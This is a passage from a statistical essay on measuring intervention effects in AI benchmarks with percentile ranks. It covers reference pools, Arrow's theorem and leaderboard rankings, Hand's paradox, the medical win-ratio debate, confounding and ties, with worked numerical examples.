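Both evaluators' figures are correct. A company that competes with the ten stronger models has reason to worry about −25, since one of its products has dropped behind five rivals. Someone who expects harm to fall in proportion to the raw score should prefer +7.5. A reader would be wrong to take either figure as the effect of the intervention in general.

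If the treated models are ahead at every position when each group is sorted by score, F₀ − F₁ is never negative, so no pool can make the effect negative. The size of the effect can still vary widely. In the earlier example of eight models, the treated ones scored 90, 84, 79 and 71 and the untreated ones 82, 76, 73 and 65, with a rank-ATE of 25 points. If these models were ranked against outside models that all scored between 76 and 79, the effect would be 50 points. If the outside models all scored above 90, it would be zero.

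### Pools that include the compared models

Leaderboards often rank the compared models and the outsiders together, as in the third row of the table. Let λ be the share of the pool that consists of the compared models, with treated and untreated versions in the same proportions as in the trial. A model's percentile in the whole pool is then λ times its percentile among the compared models plus (1 − λ) times its percentile among the outsiders. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

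Coefficient = λ × rank-ATE + (1 − λ) × fixed-reference effect

This formula isn't in Lei's paper either, but the only assumption it rests on is his partial additivity, which makes the first part equal to the rank-ATE whatever share of the compared models is treated. In the example, λ is 4/14, so the coefficient is (4/14 × 0) + (10/14 × −25) = −17.9. The formula also applies to the three-arm experiment described earlier, in which a rank-ATE of 24 points fell to 16. There λ was two thirds, and the fixed-reference effect was zero because every model in the third arm scored above all the others.

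This estimand depends on the size of the study. Suppose the outside pool has 100 models, the rank-ATE is zero and the fixed-reference effect is −25 points. A trial with both versions of 10 base models adds 20 models to the pool, and the coefficient is −20.8. A trial with 100 base models adds 200, and the coefficient is −8.3. A larger sample therefore changes the quantity being estimated, as well as the precision of the estimate. Reporting the rank-ATE and the fixed-reference effect separately avoids this problem.

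### When a new model changes the order of two others

Adding models to a benchmark can't reverse the order of two models already on it, but it can reverse the order of two average percentiles. The example above averages the percentiles of several models on one benchmark, and the same arithmetic also applies to a leaderboard, which averages one model's percentiles across several benchmarks.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, gave a small example. One model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tasks, and another scores 12, 12 and 8. The second wins two of the three comparisons, for a mean win rate of 67% against 33%. Then a third model enters with scores of 9, 9 and 9:

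| Model | Scores | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 10, 10 | 33% | 67% |
| Second | 12, 12, 8 | 67% | 67% |
| Newcomer | 9, 9, 9 | – | 17% |

The newcomer scores below the first model on every task but above the second on the last task, so adding it favours the first model. Adding another model with the newcomer's scores would put the first model ahead, 78% to 67%. The original two models' average scores stay at 10 and 10.7.

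Something similar happened on HELM when it ranked models by mean win rate. In a 2023 version with 37 models, Perlitz and colleagues found that the top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the pool included Cohere Medium, a weaker model. They argued that such cases are to be expected, because developers usually release a model in several sizes that share its strengths. The largest version then wins almost every comparison with the smaller ones, while rivals win only some of theirs. In calculations by Gordienko and colleagues, mean win rate was the hardest rule to exploit by training on a benchmark's tasks, but the choice of models in the pool can change the ranking even when nobody cheats.

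Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, placed the problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's rankings into one. They treated each task as a voter and used an example with nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after D enters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
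| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, and C wins 7. Afterwards, B wins 19 of 27, A wins 16 and C wins 9. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A, but their rankings give 16, and the order is the same.) Adding D breaks the tie between A and B, although A, B and C keep the same order relative to each other on every task. As with the model added in the previous example, D ranks below B on all nine tasks, so B gains nine wins from it, while A gains only six.

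The economist Kenneth Arrow called the property that fails here the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the overall order of two candidates to depend only on how each voter orders those two. Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no rule for combining rankings can have this property and also meet three other conditions. The rule must produce a consistent order for every possible set of rankings, it must put one candidate above another when every voter does, and no single voter may always decide the result. Zhang and Hardt adapted the theorem to benchmarks, so replacing the mean win rate with another rule based on ranks can't solve the problem for every possible set of results.

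Zhang and Hardt measured how much this matters in practice, which the theorem doesn't establish. They took eleven evaluation suites that ranked models by win rate, including three parts of HELM and seven parts of HEIM, a related suite for image generators. In each suite, they ranked the top fifth of models among themselves, then added a subset of the remaining models and checked whether their order had changed. In more than half of the suites, at least one of these top models moved at least half the length of the ranking.

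A shift of half the ranking's length is small in the smaller suites. Each part of HEIM had 26 models, so the top fifth had about five, and half the length of that ranking is two places. Each part of HELM had 67 models, with about 13 in the top fifth, so the same shift would be six places. Zhang and Hardt also searched for the subset of models that changed the ranking most, so their results show how far a pool could distort a ranking, which is more than an ordinary release of new models would be likely to do. The results also describe older suites, since HELM later moved to mean scores.

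They found that adding models changed the rankings more in suites whose tasks differed more in how they ordered the models, with a correlation of 0.61. This makes sense, because if every task ranks the models identically, adding another model cannot change their order. The finding should carry over to current suites. A suite that combines capability and safety tasks is likely to contain tasks that order the models differently, so its rankings depend more on which models are included than those from a set of similar mathematics tests.

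### Rankings built from people's votes

Arenas usually turn people's votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a score. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. Like percentiles, these scores depend on which opponents take part. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that including or removing one family of models changes other models' ranks.

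*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports only small changes after adjusting Chatbot Arena scores for the fact that some models are versions of one another. Scores moved by an average of 2.2 points on the arena's scale, and no model moved by more than three places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, so there was little to adjust for. Adjusting instead for how similar the models' answers were moved scores in another set of votes by up to 21 points.

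The two results are compatible because removing a whole family takes away many comparisons, while the adjustment keeps them and changes their interpretation. Still, the second result suggests that related models need not be a serious problem when a pool is large and varied.

### Score averages are sensitive to something else

Adding new models doesn't change the existing models' average raw scores, but Zhang and Hardt criticised averages too. They objected to the hidden weights described earlier and to the way an average rewards progress on tasks where progress is easy. To measure the problem, they calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This leaves the expected order of the models on that task unchanged but shrinks the gaps between them.

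Suppose model X scores 90% and 60% on two yes-or-no tasks, and model Y scores 70% and 75%. X has the higher average, 75% against 72.5%. If half of the first task's answers become random, X's expected score on it falls to 70% and Y's to 60%. Y then has the higher average, 67.5% against 65%.

Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that would change each ranking most. Among the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tasks, the noise reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. When they limited the noise to half of each task's answers, it still reversed 13% of pairs and moved one model by about 45 places. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older suites with more similar tasks, noise without this limit reversed about 11% and 12% of pairs, respectively.

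This criticism is sound, but it concerns how tasks are weighted. Random answers shrink every gap between models' scores on a task by the same proportion, which has the same effect as reducing that task's weight. Evaluators therefore have to defend the weights if they use raw scores and the pool of models if they use percentiles. Weights have the practical advantage of staying fixed until the evaluator changes them, whereas the pool changes whenever the leaderboard adds another developer's new model.

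### When the order of two models can be independent of the rest

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule for combining rankings must work for every possible set of them. Real benchmarks may never produce the sets that cause problems. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often benchmarks avoid them, using HELM's results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The metrics, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, act as the voters, and each subject gets its own ranking.

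They first confirmed that averages of ranks are unstable. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by average rank on those three metrics and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a model whose addition reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15. In world history, adding a version of Llama 2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it ran faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore moved Claude 3 Opus down one place on running time without changing GPT-3.5's place.

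Pairwise majority avoids this, because it ranks one model above another if more metrics favour it, whatever other models are present. Its weakness is that the results can run in a circle, with each of three models beating the next. *Beyond Arrow* examines three conditions, each of which rules out circles:

- **Single-peaked rankings.** Someone can place the models along a line so that each metric has a favourite, and its ranking falls steadily in both directions from there.
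- **Group-separable rankings.** Within any set of three or more models, all the metrics agree on some group that belongs entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Near-agreement.** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two conditions also require an odd number of metrics. A comparison of GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 on questions about human ageing illustrates the first condition. The newer GPT-4 was the most accurate, the older GPT-4 had the shortest output, and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. These rankings are still single-peaked if the models are ordered with the older GPT-4 in the middle. The older GPT-4 beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, and adding a fourth model wouldn't change those results.

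Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5% of them, at least one condition held on all 57 subjects. When every metric measured accuracy, rankings were single-peaked throughout in 411 of 415 combinations. Those metrics were four slightly different ways of checking whether an answer matched the correct one, so little disagreement was possible. When a combination included running time or output length, the figure fell to 33%.

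The number of models also matters. With three metrics, 93% of the rankings for single subjects were single-peaked when there were three models, but only 23% were when there were nine. Leaderboards with dozens of models will seldom meet this condition. In the OpenML collection, which has seven classifiers, only four of the 80 data sets met any of the conditions.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a consistent ranking can exist even when they fail. Pairwise majority still produced one on 40 of the 80 OpenML data sets, and on another 21 a single model beat all the others. *Beyond Arrow* therefore recommends checking the majority results directly when the conditions fail. If the results contain circles and no model beats all the others, the evaluator should report a shortlist of the smallest group of models whose members each beat every model outside it.

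Pairwise majority is more useful for choosing among products than for measuring an intervention, because it ranks models but doesn't measure how large the differences are. It therefore can't replace a percentile effect. As a check, though, an evaluator can count the benchmarks on which the treated version of a model outscores the untreated version, since that count doesn't depend on which other models are ranked.

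### Pools that change between two measurements

Suppose a model is at the 80th percentile of a leaderboard with 100 models. If 50 stronger models join, 80 of the 150 models score at or below it, so its percentile falls to 53 even though its score hasn't changed. A before-and-after comparison on a live leaderboard mixes this decline with the effect of any intervention. In the same way, the early adopters of a safety measure seemed to get worse when everyone else adopted it.

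One possible remedy is to add a control group, a design economists call difference-in-differences. The developer trains some models and leaves others unchanged, and the evaluator subtracts the controls' change in average percentile from the treated models' change. With raw scores instead of percentiles, this estimates the average effect on the treated models if both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount without the training.

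Lei shows that the method can fail with percentiles even when the pool contains nothing but the treated models and the controls. He replaces the usual assumption with one suited to ranks: without the intervention, the chance that a random model from the treated group outscores a random control would have stayed the same. The natural target is the rank effect on the treated, which compares the treated models' later scores with the scores that the same group would have had without treatment. It is the chance that a random draw from the first set is at least as high as a random draw from the second, minus one half. By Lei's Theorem 5.4, the estimate converges to something else:

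P(treated group, with treatment ≥ controls) − P(treated group, without treatment ≥ controls)

All of these scores are from the later date. The expression is a fixed-reference effect with the controls as the outside pool, so it depends on where the controls score. Ranking only among the treated models or only among the controls gives the same limit, so neither removes this dependence.

Here is a case where the difference is large. The controls don't change, and the treated models wouldn't have changed without treatment:

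| | Before | After | After, without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated models | 10, 60, 80 | 20, 40, 90 | 10, 60, 80 |
| Controls | 50, 52, 54 | 50, 52, 54 | 50, 52, 54 |

The treated models' scores change by +10, −20 and +10, so the raw effect is zero. To find the rank effect on the treated, we compare each of their treated scores (20, 40 and 90) with each of their untreated scores (10, 60 and 80). The treated score is higher in five of the nine pairs, or 55.6%, which gives an effect of +5.6 percentile points.

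The estimate on ranks is −33 percentile points, which is far from both. The treated models outscore the controls in six of the nine pairs before the intervention and in three afterwards. Two of the three treated models improved, but neither passed a control. The third fell from 60 to 40 and dropped behind all three controls, whose scores lie close together between those values.

Lei's remedy is to change the pool at the later date. The evaluator keeps the earlier percentiles but ranks the later scores of both groups against the scores the treated models would have had without treatment. In the example, those scores are 10, 60 and 80. Against them, the treated models at 20 and 40 are each at the 33rd percentile and the one at 90 is at the 100th, for an average of 55.6. The controls are all at the 33rd, so the later gap is 22.2 points. The earlier gap, from ranking all six models together,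 is 66.7 minus 50, or 16.7 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one gives +5.6, the correct answer.

The difficulty is that in most economic studies nobody observes the distribution without treatment, and Lei's assumption about ranks isn't enough to estimate it. He points to stronger assumptions, including one that Susan Athey and Guido Imbens call changes-in-changes. Under this assumption, two units with the same earlier score would have the same later score without treatment, whichever group they belong to, so an analyst can use the controls' changes to predict what would have happened to the treated units. In the example above, this would help little, because the controls score between 50 and 54, and their changes can't show how a model at 10 or 80 would have changed.

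AI researchers who kept a copy of each model from before the training can measure the missing distribution directly by rerunning the old copies at the later date on the same version of the benchmark. They can't do this for a model available only through a company's service if the company has withdrawn the old version.

### Choosing and reporting a pool

In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer, Reflection, rescaled results between two reference scores and raised the upper one as stronger models appeared. The report therefore warns that aggregate scores "are only directly comparable when computed using the same reference set".

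The warning matters even for linear rescaling, which keeps the gaps within a benchmark in proportion. Suppose two benchmarks both have reference scores of 50 and 70, which become 0 and 1. Model X scores 66 and 54, which become 0.8 and 0.2, for an average of 0.5. Model Y scores 58 and 60, which become 0.4 and 0.5, for an average of 0.45. If the upper reference on the first benchmark rises to 90, X's average falls to 0.3 and Y's to 0.35, so Y now ranks above X. The order changes because the new reference halves the weight of the first benchmark. Reflection held the references fixed within each comparison, but it notes that its margins of error leave out uncertainty about the references.

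Evaluators can do the same with percentiles by fixing the pool before seeing the results and publishing the exact model versions, their raw scores and the rule for ties. If the pool isn't fixed in advance, someone could choose among the four pools in the earlier table after seeing the scores and report an answer as low as −25 or as high as +25. The pool should also match the question. If it contains the products a customer could buy today, the effect is the change in the share of those products that a model outscores, which the customer can interpret in a way they couldn't if the pool were whichever models happened to have public scores.

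Frozen pools go out of date. Once the treated and untreated models both outscore every model in the pool, the fixed-reference effect is zero, however much their scores differ. The evaluator then needs a newer pool, and should recalculate the old results with it before comparing them with new ones.

Each near-duplicate model in the pool adds weight to its part of the score range. In the example with ten outside models, suppose the five between 71.5 and 73.5 are all versions of one model. If the evaluator counts them as one, that range holds a sixth of the pool instead of half, and the effect shrinks from −25 to −8.3 percentile points. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) takes this approach with public scores for 354 model configurations. It puts related configurations of the same base model into one release group, which leaves 316 groups, and averages within each group first. The evaluator still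 has to decide which models count as related. The grouping should apply only to the outside models, because the treated and untreated versions of a base model are also closely related, and the study is meant to measure the difference between them.

Evaluators can report results under several pools. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which measures how conventional the answers of 105 language models are, rescored each model against a pool that excluded its relatives. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.993, and a pool with equal numbers of models from three release periods gave 0.986. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, which had many relatives in the original pool, moved from 25th to 17th. A high overall correlation can therefore hide a sizeable change for one model, which matters because a study of an intervention may depend on only a few models. Publishing the raw scores of the treated and untreated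 models lets readers calculate the effect against the pool they care about.

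## When ranks, averages and individual changes disagree

Holding the reference pool fixed doesn't settle whether an intervention worked. Even when an evaluator ranks only the treated and untreated models, the rank-ATE can be positive while the average score falls. The rank-ATE and the change in average score can also both be negative when most of the models improved.

### When the rank-ATE and the raw effect have the same sign

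Lei gives three situations in which the rank-ATE and the raw effect must point the same way:

- The intervention shifts the whole distribution of scores by a constant, whatever the distribution's shape.
- Both distributions are symmetric around their centres, even if one is more spread out than the other.
- One distribution is better at every level, which is the stochastic dominance described earlier.

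In the first two cases, the difference between a random treated score and a random untreated score is distributed symmetrically around the raw effect. So if the raw effect is positive, the treated score is higher more than half the time.

The share of pairs won can give the right sign for an effect but mislead about its size. If a treatment helps everybody by the same amount, the treated side always wins at least half of the pairs, but it may win barely more than half if the gain is small compared with the spread of scores. Eckles (2023), in *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, overstates this by writing that the treated side could win almost none of the pairs.

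The first two conditions are hard to meet on benchmarks. A model at 98% can't gain five points, so an intervention can't shift every score equally, and scores near a ceiling tend to bunch at the top with a tail below. Dominance can still hold when there is a ceiling, but it fails if an intervention helps most models a little and harms a few badly. Safety training might do this if it made most models slightly safer but broke the existing safeguards of a few.

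Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. Nine tenths of the models gain 2 points and one tenth lose 30, regardless of their starting scores. The raw effect is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30, or −1.2 points. The models that gain have a rank-ATE of +11.1 percentile points, and those that lose have one of −50 because they then score below almost every untreated model. The overall rank-ATE is therefore 0.9 × 11.1 − 0.1 × 50, or +5.0.

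If the damaged models lost 60 points instead of 30, the raw effect would drop to −4.2, but the rank-ATE would stay at +5.0 because a model that already loses nearly every comparison can't fall any further in rank.

 

### Hand's paradox

The rank-ATE and the raw effect can also agree with each other and conflict with what happened to most of the models. Here are three invented base models, with places counted from the lowest of the six scores:

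| Base model | Score without | Score with | Change in score | Change in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 61 | +1 | 2nd to 3rd |
| Second | 70 | 71 | +1 | 4th to 5th |
| Third | 80 | 55 | −25 | 6th to 1st |

Two of the three models improve, so the share improved is 67%, but the mean falls by 7.7 points, from 70 to 62.3. The treated score is higher in only three of the nine possible pairs of treated and untreated scores, so the rank-ATE is 1/3 − 1/2, or −16.7 percentile points.

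Statisticians call this Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who described it in 1992. Eckles repeats Hand's example, in which three people's outcomes go from 5 to 0, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. The paradox can occur even when one distribution dominates the other. In the table, the sorted treated scores (55, 61, 71) are lower than the sorted untreated scores (60, 70, 80) at every position, yet most of the models improved.

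The last column shows why. The first two models rise one place each and the third falls five. Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020), in *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, report a 2018 result by Michael Fay and others that the rank-ATE equals the average change in each individual's percentile, measured in a pool with equal numbers of treated and untreated outcomes. Here that average is a fall of one place out of six, or −16.7 percentile points. The share improved counts all three changes equally, regardless of size.

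Lei lists as a limitation that the rank-ATE is not an average of individual effects, which seems to contradict Fay's result. They differ because Lei requires each individual's effect to depend only on that individual's two outcomes, whereas a change in percentile also depends on everyone else's. Suppose the same three changes happen to models that start at 60, 60.4 and 60.8. The new scores are 61, 61.4 and 35.8. The share improved is still 67% and the mean still falls by 7.7, but the treated score is now higher than the untreated score in six of the nine pairs, so the rank-ATE is +16.7.

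Hand also showed that the paradox can occur with ordinary-looking distributions. According to Greenland and colleagues, if both groups' scores are normal with the same spread, a reversal is possible whenever the means differ by less than 1.35 standard deviations. That covers every rank-ATE between about −33 and +33 percentile points. This doesn't mean reversals are common, since they require a particular pattern of gains and losses, but data on two separate groups can't rule them out.

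People often miss the distinction. One of the most downloaded articles in *The American Statistician*, published in 2016, described the probability behind the rank-ATE as the proportion of patients who get worse. In its example, patients on a weight-loss drug ended up one pound lighter on average than those on a placebo, and a random drug patient was heavier than a random placebo patient 48.6% of the time. Greenland and colleagues reply that the drug would have harmed no one if it had made every patient one pound lighter.

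### What separate groups can tell us about individuals

Lei suggests an alternative to the rank-ATE, based on the chance that an individual does at least as well with the treatment as without it. When each person is observed either with or without the treatment, but not both, researchers can usually only bound this chance. The lower bound is the largest net share of people that the treatment lifts past any one score, and the upper bound is 100% minus the largest net share it pushes below any one score.

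In the three-model example, these bounds are 0% and 67%. The true figure was 67%, but the same six scores would also fit if 60 had become 55, 70 had become 61 and 80 had become 71, so that every model got worse.

Krueger found a gain of 5 percentile points for small classes in kindergarten. If the test scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, that gain would be consistent with anywhere from 7% to 100% of pupils doing better in a small class. Testing more pupils would make the estimate of the gain more precise but would hardly narrow this range.

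### The dispute over the win ratio

Medical researchers are debating the same problem because the win ratio has become popular in trials of heart and kidney disease, which record several outcomes with no common unit. To calculate it, researchers compare every treated patient with every control patient on the most serious outcome and, if the two tie, on the next. They might first compare who died earlier, then strokes, then hospital stays for heart failure. The win ratio is the number of pairs the treated patients win divided by the number they lose. Without ties, a rank-ATE of 5 percentile points corresponds to a win ratio of 55/45, or 1.22.

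Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues, most of them statisticians at drug companies, use a three-patient version of Hand's paradox in *Interpretational Challenges of the Win Ratio in Analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025). The win ratio is 0.5, which suggests harm, but it would be 2 if they could compare each patient's results on both treatments. They think the second comparison is closer to what doctors and patients want to know, although it isn't possible in an ordinary trial. They would keep the win ratio as a measure of how far apart two groups are, and report each outcome separately.

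Even and Josse (2026), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, go further and propose a replacement. In their example, a treatment helps most patients slightly but moves a minority, a share α of all patients, from the best outcomes to the worst. The treated side then wins (1 − α)² of the pairs. If α is 30%, the treatment helps 70% of patients but wins only 49% of the pairs.

Even and Josse therefore compare each patient with the most similar patient in the other group. They applied this method to CRASH-3, a brain-injury drug trial with more than 12,000 patients, and found a significant effect where the usual methods had not. The choice of measure can change the conclusion, but a significant result isn't evidence that the new measure is closer to the truth about individuals. The matched patients are still different people. Even and Josse acknowledge that their measure equals the individual one only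 under strong assumptions, such as that a patient's two potential outcomes are unrelated once the recorded characteristics are known. Greenland and colleagues had already argued that the two outcomes would probably remain highly correlated among patients with the same characteristics.

*Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) also favours comparisons within the same individual. It notes that the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only under strong assumptions, such as a constant effect.

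Many researchers defend the population-level comparison. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Mann–Whitney-Type Causal Effects for Right-Censored Survival Outcomes*, call such effects clinically relevant and easy to interpret. Pocock, in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, explains how to use the win ratio well, warns about misuse and recommends complementary measures. *The win ratio* (May 2026), an item in a European cardiology journal, calls it "a valuable addition to the toolbox". The debate has sometimes been heated. Among the 2025 articles that Thomsen and colleagues cite, one declares that ranked composite outcomes are "here to stay", and another asks whether the win ratio is a sign of "academic desperation or investigator decadence".

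The critics are right that winning 55% of pairs doesn't mean helping 55% of patients. But the defenders' population-level figure has a practical advantage, because a randomised trial can estimate it without guessing how each patient would have done on the other treatment. *Who's Winning?* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure for trials that randomise whole hospitals or schools, and shows that analysts must also choose whether to weight individuals or groups equally. In the paper's invented trial, the treatment helps patients in large hospitals and harms patients in small ones, so the win ratio is 2.24 if every patient counts equally and 0.88 if every hospital does. An AI evaluator would face the same choice with model families of different sizes.

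Neither side's count measures how much anyone improved or got worse. Eckles quotes the statistician Thomas Lumley, who argues that when a treatment helps some people and harms others, and nobody can predict which, the verdict has to depend on the size of the gains and losses. That objection applies equally to the share improved and the rank-ATE. *Weighted Composite Endpoints Approach* (Barnhart, 2026) offers an alternative to the win ratio that weights the outcomes, so researchers have to say how much each one matters.

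### Running the same model twice

AI evaluators can often test saved copies of a model with and without the intervention, so they can observe the share improved, which medical researchers can usually only bound. This is an inference from how evaluations work, since neither Lei nor the medical papers discuss AI models. The closest medical equivalent is a crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn. Greenland and colleagues accept that such a trial can reveal individual effects if the outcome is temporary, the first treatment has no lasting effect and nothing else changes over time. Saved copies meet these conditions well because testing one copy doesn't alter the other.

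Like the rank-ATE, the share improved stays the same under any increasing rescaling of the scores, and it needs no reference pool.

Paired results also show which models got worse. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* points out that a treatment with no average effect can still help many people and harm many others, and gives this as a reason to look for the groups that benefit. In the three-model example, a developer could apply the intervention to only the first two models, which would raise the mean from 70 to 70.7 instead of lowering it to 62.3. The developer should confirm the choice on fresh prompts, because some apparent losses will be due to chance.

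Chance also distorts the share of models that appear to improve. Suppose an intervention raises every model's true score by one point, and each measured score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Only about 64% would appear to improve, although all of them did. Longer tests or repeated runs would bring the figure closer to 100%.

The reported share of models that improved also depends on how unchanged scores are counted, especially on benchmarks where many models already score 100%. If an intervention improves half the models and leaves the other half unchanged, counting a tie as half an improvement gives 75%, while Lei's "at least as high" rule gives 100%. Reporting the shares that improved, stayed the same and got worse avoids the problem.

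Pairing is less clear when the intervention changes the original training data, because there is no finished model to copy. The developer has to train two models from scratch, and they may differ for reasons unrelated to the data. Even a fine-tuning result comes from a single run, and a second run with different random settings might help a model that the first one harmed.

### Interventions that beat one another in a circle

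Comparisons by rank have another weakness when there are more than two interventions. Thomsen and colleagues give an example with three treatments, which here become interventions tested on three models each:

- A: 2, 4, 9
- B: 1, 6, 8
- C: 3, 5, 7

A, B and C all have a mean of 5, but A beats B in five of the nine pairs, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. The winner of each comparison has a rank-ATE of +5.6 percentile points, so a developer who kept switching to the winner would cycle through all three indefinitely.

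Pairing the scores by base model doesn't remove the cycle. If each list gives scores for the same three base models in the same order, A scores higher than B on two of the three models, B scores higher than C on two, and C scores higher than A on two.

Such circles can't occur if every pair of interventions meets one of Lei's three conditions, because the rank-ATE then always has the same sign as the difference in means, and means can't form a circle. Without those conditions, circles are possible. According to slides from ViCBiostat, an Australian biostatistics centre, no single summary number agrees with the Wilcoxon test. Lumley adds, in the passage Eckles quotes, that any test free of circles must reduce each group to one number and compare those numbers.

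A fixed outside pool does exactly that. Each intervention gets an average percentile among the outside models, and the three averages always have a consistent order. But the order depends on the pool:

| Scores of the outside models | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All between 2 and 3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100 |
| All between 5 and 6 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| All between 8 and 9 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |

Intervention C comes first against weak models, B against middling ones and A against strong ones. If the evaluator instead ranks all nine scores together, the three interventions tie, as they do on raw averages.

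## Whether real evaluation suites meet the theorem's conditions

Most of the examples so far compared groups of models that differed only in the intervention, with exact scores and few ties. Lei proves that a regression on percentiles estimates the rank-ATE under similar conditions: random assignment, independent units, continuous scores, and a raw score for each model that depends only on that model's own treatment. Public benchmark results usually violate several of these conditions. Some violations are easy to repair, but others can make an intervention that does nothing appear to have a large effect.

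### Developers choose their own methods

Suppose half the models in a pool are small and half are large, and every large model outscores every small one. Developers apply a safety method to 80% of the large models and 20% of the small ones, and the method has no effect. The treated models still average the 65th percentile and the untreated ones the 35th, so a regression without controls estimates a gain of 30 percentile points. Controlling for size reduces the estimate to zero.

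Lei's Theorem 3.4 covers comparisons like this one. It assumes that, among models with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how well a model would score with or without it. Every kind of model must also have some chance of being treated and some chance of being untreated. In addition, either the probability of treatment or the average percentile without treatment must be linear in the controls. If the controls are just labels for each model's family, the probability of treatment is always linear in them.

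According to the theorem, the coefficient then converges to a weighted average of the rank-ATEs within groups of similar models. If developers treat a share π of a group, each model in it gets a weight proportional to π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when π is a half and 0.09 when π is a tenth. Take two families of equal size with rank-ATEs of 10 and 40 percentile points. If developers treat half of the first family and a tenth of the second, the weighted average is 17.9 points, compared with a simple average of 25. When only the second linearity condition holds, some weights can be negative, which happens if a straight line fitted to treatment rates predicts a rate above 100% for the largest models.

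Theorem 3.4 needs a correction, however. The last step of its proof treats a group's gain in percentile among all the models as the group's own rank-ATE. Suppose there are two equally large families of models, and half of each receives training. The training raises scores from about 10 to about 11 in one family and from about 90 to about 91 in the other, and every treated model outscores every untreated model in its family. Each family's rank-ATE is 50 points, so Theorem 3.4 gives 50. But if the analyst ranks all the models together, the coefficient is 25. Lei's Theorem 3.3, on controls in randomised experiments, also gives 25.

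Theorem 3.4 holds if the analyst ranks models within their own families before running the regression. If the analyst ranks all the models together, the coefficient is a weighted average of each family's percentile gain, so it depends on the other families' scores.

*Conditional Rank-Rank Regression* explains that ranking first and then removing the influence of the controls gives a different answer from doing it the other way round, because ranking isn't a linear operation. In Swiss data, the association between fathers' and sons' income ranks was 62% as strong when the researchers ranked people against others with similar characteristics. Their method can handle controls that few models share exactly, such as parameter count, by estimating the whole distribution of scores for each value of the controls. A few dozen models would rarely be enough to do that well.

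Controls can remove only recorded differences. A developer that adopts a new safety method may also have better data or more experienced staff. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by training two copies of each base model identically except for the method. Both groups then contain the same model sizes and families, so the comparison needs no controls to remove bias. However, the result applies directly only to the base models tested, and the experiment is expensive to run on large models.

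The condition that a model's score depends only on its own treatment is easier to meet. It usually holds on a benchmark with fixed answers. It fails in an arena, where a model's score can drop because its opponents improved. It can also fail if a developer trains an untreated model on the outputs of a treated one.

### Near-copies of one model

Many entries on public leaderboards are versions of the same base model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 open models, nine of which were fine-tunes or versions edited to stop them refusing requests. Like its main data source, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. That makes sense for someone choosing a setting, but ten settings of one model don't provide ten independent tests of an intervention.

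A standard formula from survey sampling gives the information lost when a sample contains near-copies. If each family has *m* models whose scores have a correlation of ρ, then *n* models estimate an average about as precisely as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Sixty models in six families of ten, with a correlation of 0.9, are equivalent to fewer than seven independent models.

The harm from similarity within families depends on how the researcher assigns the treatment. If three of the six families receive it, there are only 20 possible assignments. Even if the treated families all outscored the untreated ones, that result would occur by chance one time in 20, and adding more fine-tunes of the same base models wouldn't change this. If the researcher instead treats half the models in every family, the similarity helps, because each family's strengths and weaknesses appear equally in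 both groups and comparisons within families are more precise.

### Ties on small or saturated tests

A test with 50 prompts has only 51 possible scores, and on an easy test many models get the highest one. Suppose four treated models score 100, 100, 100 and 90, and four untreated models score 100, 100, 90 and 80. The treated side wins seven of the 16 pairs, ties seven and loses two. The regression's answer depends on which percentile the tied models get:

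| Percentile for tied models | Mean, treated | Mean, untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible ("at or below") | 84.4 | 62.5 | 21.9 |
| Middle | 64.1 | 48.4 | 15.6 |
| Lowest possible | 43.8 | 34.4 | 9.4 |

Only the middle rule matches the share of pairs won when a tie counts as half a win. Its result also doesn't depend on whether the benchmark reports safe or unsafe responses. Under the "at or below" rule, ranking the same models by their percentage of unsafe responses would give a difference of 9.4 points instead of 21.9.

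Breaking ties at random, as Lei suggests, gives 15.6 on average. But with so few models, a single draw could give anything from −6.3 to +37.5, so the analyst should average many draws or use the middle rule.

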